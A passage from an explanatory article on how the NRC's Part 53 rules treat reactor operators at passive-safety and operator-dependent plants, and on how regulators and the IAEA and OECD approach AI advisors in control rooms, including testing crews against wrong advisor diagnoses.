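The criteria do not set a number of hours, so even if a reactor had three days of passive cooling, the NRC would still have to decide whether refilling the tank on the fourth day was an important human action.

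### Operators at each kind of plant

The two classes differ in how operators get their licences and in what the plant must prove about staffing. The staffing rules are in the eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* (2026), and the training rules for self-reliant plants are in its *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* (2026).

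| | Interaction-dependent plant | Self-reliant plant |
|---|---|---|
| Role of operators in the safety case | The plant may count on their actions | The plant may not count on their actions |
| Licence | The NRC licenses each operator individually, for six years | The rule itself licenses anyone who holds the job and meets the requirements |
| Requalification examination | At least every 24 months | At an interval the plant proposes and the NRC approves |
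| Staffing | Enough operators to maintain the safety functions, with human factors analysis to support the numbers | Enough to monitor fuelled reactors continually and keep someone responsible at all times |
| Shutdown | Operators can start it immediately from where they are | The same |

Neither class has a fixed minimum crew, unlike plants under the older rules. An operator may also hold a licence for reactors at different sites if the operator's employer holds the plants' licences. A commenter, citing the causes of early nuclear accidents, asked for a manager on every shift with authority over all operations, but the NRC called this too restrictive.

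The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators* (2026) requires operators at self-reliant plants to be able to understand plant data, assess emergencies, start a shutdown, direct maintenance staff and notify the authorities. They must also practise on the plant's controls or a simulator. A commenter argued that the simulator rules were an excessive burden when no safety function depends on these operators, but the NRC kept the rules.

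Part 53 also requires plants of both classes to have engineering expertise available to the shift for situations that procedures and training do not cover. This expertise must come from someone who knows the plant and has either a suitable degree or a professional engineer's licence. That person could consult an AI advisor, but the advisor could not fill the role.

The other provision, in the eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* (2026), lets a plant depart from its licence conditions in an emergency if the public needs immediate protection and no permitted action would clearly do as well. A senior operator, or a generally licensed operator at a self-reliant plant, must approve the departure first. At a self-reliant plant, that person may never have handled a serious event, so the rule leaves the least foreseeable decision to someone with very little practice, which is close to Bainbridge's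 original complaint.

### The case for needing operators less

Bainbridge's exception for systems that are simple and inexpensive to shut down did not fully apply to reactors, because their fuel keeps producing decay heat after shutdown. Passive cooling largely solves this problem, at least for the first few days.

Passive cooling also avoids most of the problems found in the experiments on people. It does not depend on anyone noticing an alarm, remembering a procedure or keeping up a rarely used skill. It does not require a correct diagnosis either, because the same flow of water removes the heat whatever caused the reactor to trip.

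When crews use AI advisors, the greatest benefit may be protection against wrong actions. At an ordinary plant, a crew that follows a wrong diagnosis might turn off cooling that the core needs. At a plant that meets the fourth criterion, the same mistake might damage equipment or keep the plant shut for months, but it should not cause a serious release of radiation in any event that the designers analysed. Operators also have time to call in other people, who may not have seen the advisor's answer and can diagnose the problem afresh from the instruments.

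The argument applies only to new plants. Most existing reactors depend on pumps, electrical power and a crew, and their owners cannot easily convert them to passive cooling. Many of these plants are likely to get AI advisors before new designs replace them.

### Events nobody analysed

All five criteria concern events that someone has analysed. The eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) defines licensing-basis events as the sequences of events considered in designing and licensing the plant. The analysis gives little assurance about sequences nobody thought of. The rule partly allows for this by requiring defence in depth, meaning at least two independent layers of protection. But an unforeseen event can defeat several layers, as the fire at Browns Ferry did.

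People can also undermine a passive system long before an accident. Suppose a technician tests a cooling line and leaves one of its valves shut. The mistake has no effect until the plant needs that line, possibly years later, and by then few people may be at the plant to notice the shut valve.

Blackett, Olson and Langerak Tottie (2026), in *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)*, call such mistakes latent errors. They reviewed the literature and interviewed experts for the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, and concluded that estimates of human error at small modular reactors will have to give latent errors more weight. Operators who do less will make fewer mistakes at the controls but also have fewer chances to make up for mistakes in the design. Maintenance and field work could affect safety more than they do today, because the plant depends heavily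 on its passive equipment being ready.

In its foreword to the report, the authority writes that no reliable operating data yet support the assumption that these reactors need fewer operators. This does not show that the assumption is wrong, since there is little public experience of running such reactors. Blackett and colleagues accept that safer designs can offset some of the uncertainty about human error, but do not say how much uncertainty regulators should tolerate. The most detailed account they found of operators' work at such a plant was an Idaho National Laboratory study of a molten salt reactor that was still a concept.

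HFES, the American professional society for human factors specialists, says in a policy statement that the NRC should keep its current human factors rules as a minimum while new plants use automation and AI to reduce staffing.

### One crew for several reactors

Some designs would put several small reactors under one crew, which could give operators more practice at handling trips. Suppose each reactor trips without warning once every two years and five crews take turns on shift. Each crew would handle a trip about once every ten years with one reactor, and about once every ten months with twelve.

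However, a crew dealing with one reactor has less attention for the other eleven. An earthquake or the loss of the power grid could also trip all twelve at once, and the crew would then need to know which reactors were cooling normally and which needed intervention. An AI advisor could help sort them, but operators would find it hard to check twelve diagnoses at the same time. A crew that gets the order wrong has time to correct it if the reactors can stay safe without operator action, but otherwise it has to divide its time among all of them.

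### Autonomous plants that still need people

A less autonomous reactor can worry the NRC's own specialists more than a highly autonomous one. *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants* (Morrow and Hughes Green, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of autonomous plant. In one, operators can do little more than shut the reactor down. The other normally runs itself but relies on people to intervene when something unforeseen happens. The second kind creates quite different human factors problems, because operators have to understand what the automation is doing and anticipate its limits.

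Morrow and Hughes Green, human factors psychologists at the NRC, write that situation awareness can decline when people rarely intervene and then have to re-engage quickly. Long periods with little to do may end in a sudden burst of difficult work. Crews already experience this pattern, which Morrow and Hughes Green expect to be more pronounced at advanced reactors. They also expect operators to struggle to maintain critical manual skills that they seldom use, and recommend regular training with realistic simulation.

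Their article offers professional judgement rather than new experiments, but it shows that the NRC's specialists expect concerns largely the same as Bainbridge's to apply to plants that nobody has built yet. Their distinction also suggests that a design can have too much automation for operators to stay in practice and too little passive safety to do without them.

In 2026 the NRC published one report on remote reactor operation, dated 13 April, and another on autonomous operation, dated 1 May, according to its *Research Information Letters* (2026). According to Morrow and Hughes Green, the first identifies the main human factors problems of running a reactor from a distant control centre or splitting the work between people on and off the site. Operators working this way need communications that keep working during faults and cyberattacks, and a clear division of authority so that nobody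 hesitates in an emergency. The second report defines autonomy and examines where the NRC will need new guidance for its reviews. Both are groundwork for guidance and place no requirements on plants. A third report, on dividing work between people and automation, had no publication date as of August.

In May, the NRC also proposed separate rules for very small reactors in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). Like Part 53, the proposal has one set of licensing rules for generally licensed operators and another for "operator-dependent facilities", so this division may spread to other plants.

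### What regulators ask of AI advice

Part 53's rules on the role of personnel do not mention AI, but some of them would help a crew catch an advisor's mistakes. For example, the control room must show directly whether relief and safety valves are open or closed, which the light at Three Mile Island did not. It must also show automatically when someone has bypassed a safety system. An operator with that information can contradict an advisor that reports the wrong valve position.

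*Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, a 2025 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), deals with AI more directly. It points out that a person who accepts every AI recommendation is not acting as a safeguard, and therefore recommends judging the system partly by how well its user performs. It also recommends training operators to tell when the AI is working properly and holding drills in which the AI fails and staff switch to manual control. These are experts' suggestions, and the IAEA describes national requirements for AI as "nascent".

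Two of the IAEA's other suggestions protect less than they seem to. The agency recommends isolating AI from systems critical to safety, such as reactor control, but an advisor with no connection to a pump can still affect it if the operator follows mistaken advice. The IAEA also describes a gradual introduction, in which software first makes recommendations alongside normal operation and gains authority as it proves reliable. But if operators approve nearly everything, their approvals won't show whether they checked the advice. Planting occasional errors in the advice would be a better test of that.

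In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's RegLab project, regulators, plant operators and developers work through an imaginary AI application together. The first round considered software that looks for anomalies in live plant data. The agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* gives as the main conclusion that explainable AI helps to justify a system's safety but is not enough on its own where the consequences are serious. This fits the experiments in which fuller explanations made people agree with an aid more often without helping them to reject its errors.

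Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that workshop participants considered checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics model, and using the AI only as a second analysis alongside conventional methods. They also wanted tight limits to keep an application from operating outside the conditions it was trained on. These measures might catch errors before the crew sees them, which is more dependable than relying on a busy operator to catch them. Participants were also concerned about the loss of human skill. But they discussed a hypothetical case over two workshops, so the exercise could not measure how crews behave. It recommended that experts develop standards for testing and validating AI.

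Guidance on displays is more established. Morrow and Hughes Green report that the fourth revision of the NRC's interface guidelines, NUREG-0700, has criteria for reviewing displays, alarms, navigation and other parts of digital control rooms. A reviewer can use these criteria to reject an advisor whose window covers an alarm or whose messages are hard to read. The criteria are less useful for judging whether an operator would believe a wrong message on a well-designed screen.

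### Testing crews when the advisor is wrong

Neither Part 53's rules on the role of personnel nor the IAEA's guidance explicitly requires a plant to show that its crew can work with an AI advisor that is wrong or switched off. The closest step is integrated system validation, a general test in which crews work through normal and abnormal scenarios on a simulator. The applicant checks that they carry out the critical actions and that their workload stays acceptable. Under NUREG-0711, the NRC's general model for human factors reviews, applicants should include failures of instruments, automation and displays among the scenarios. An advisor that stops working would count as such a failure, but an applicant could more easily leave out a scenario in which the advisor gives a plausible but wrong diagnosis.

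The NRC expects self-reliant plants to need little additional human factors review. This is reasonable if the safety analysis is right, but crews who will rarely intervene may also be tested least on their ability to do so.

Engineers can calculate how long a core will stay cool if nobody acts, and how many minutes a crew has before it must act. They can also search for human actions that would disable the cooling, and show that no signal from an AI advisor reaches a valve. These results apply only to the accidents analysed, and only if the plant matches its drawings. Only tests with crews can measure whether a supervisor will notice that the advisor has missed a second fault, or how long the crew will take to abandon a wrong diagnosis.

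Such tests would need many runs to prove high reliability. A plant would need 29 tests without a miss to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its crews catch at least 90 per cent of the advisor's errors, because crews that catch exactly 90 per cent would still catch 29 in a row about 5 per cent of the time. Showing that crews catch at least 99 per cent of errors, with the same confidence, would take 299 tests without a miss. Five crews could complete 30 tests by doing six each, but the first planted error would put them on guard and make the later tests less realistic.

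A smaller set of tests could still reveal a serious weakness. If three out of five crews followed the same wrong diagnosis, the plant would have good reason to change the advisor or the training before putting the advisor into use. The plant would also have to repeat the tests after a year or two to find out whether its crews had lost skill since they began using the advisor.
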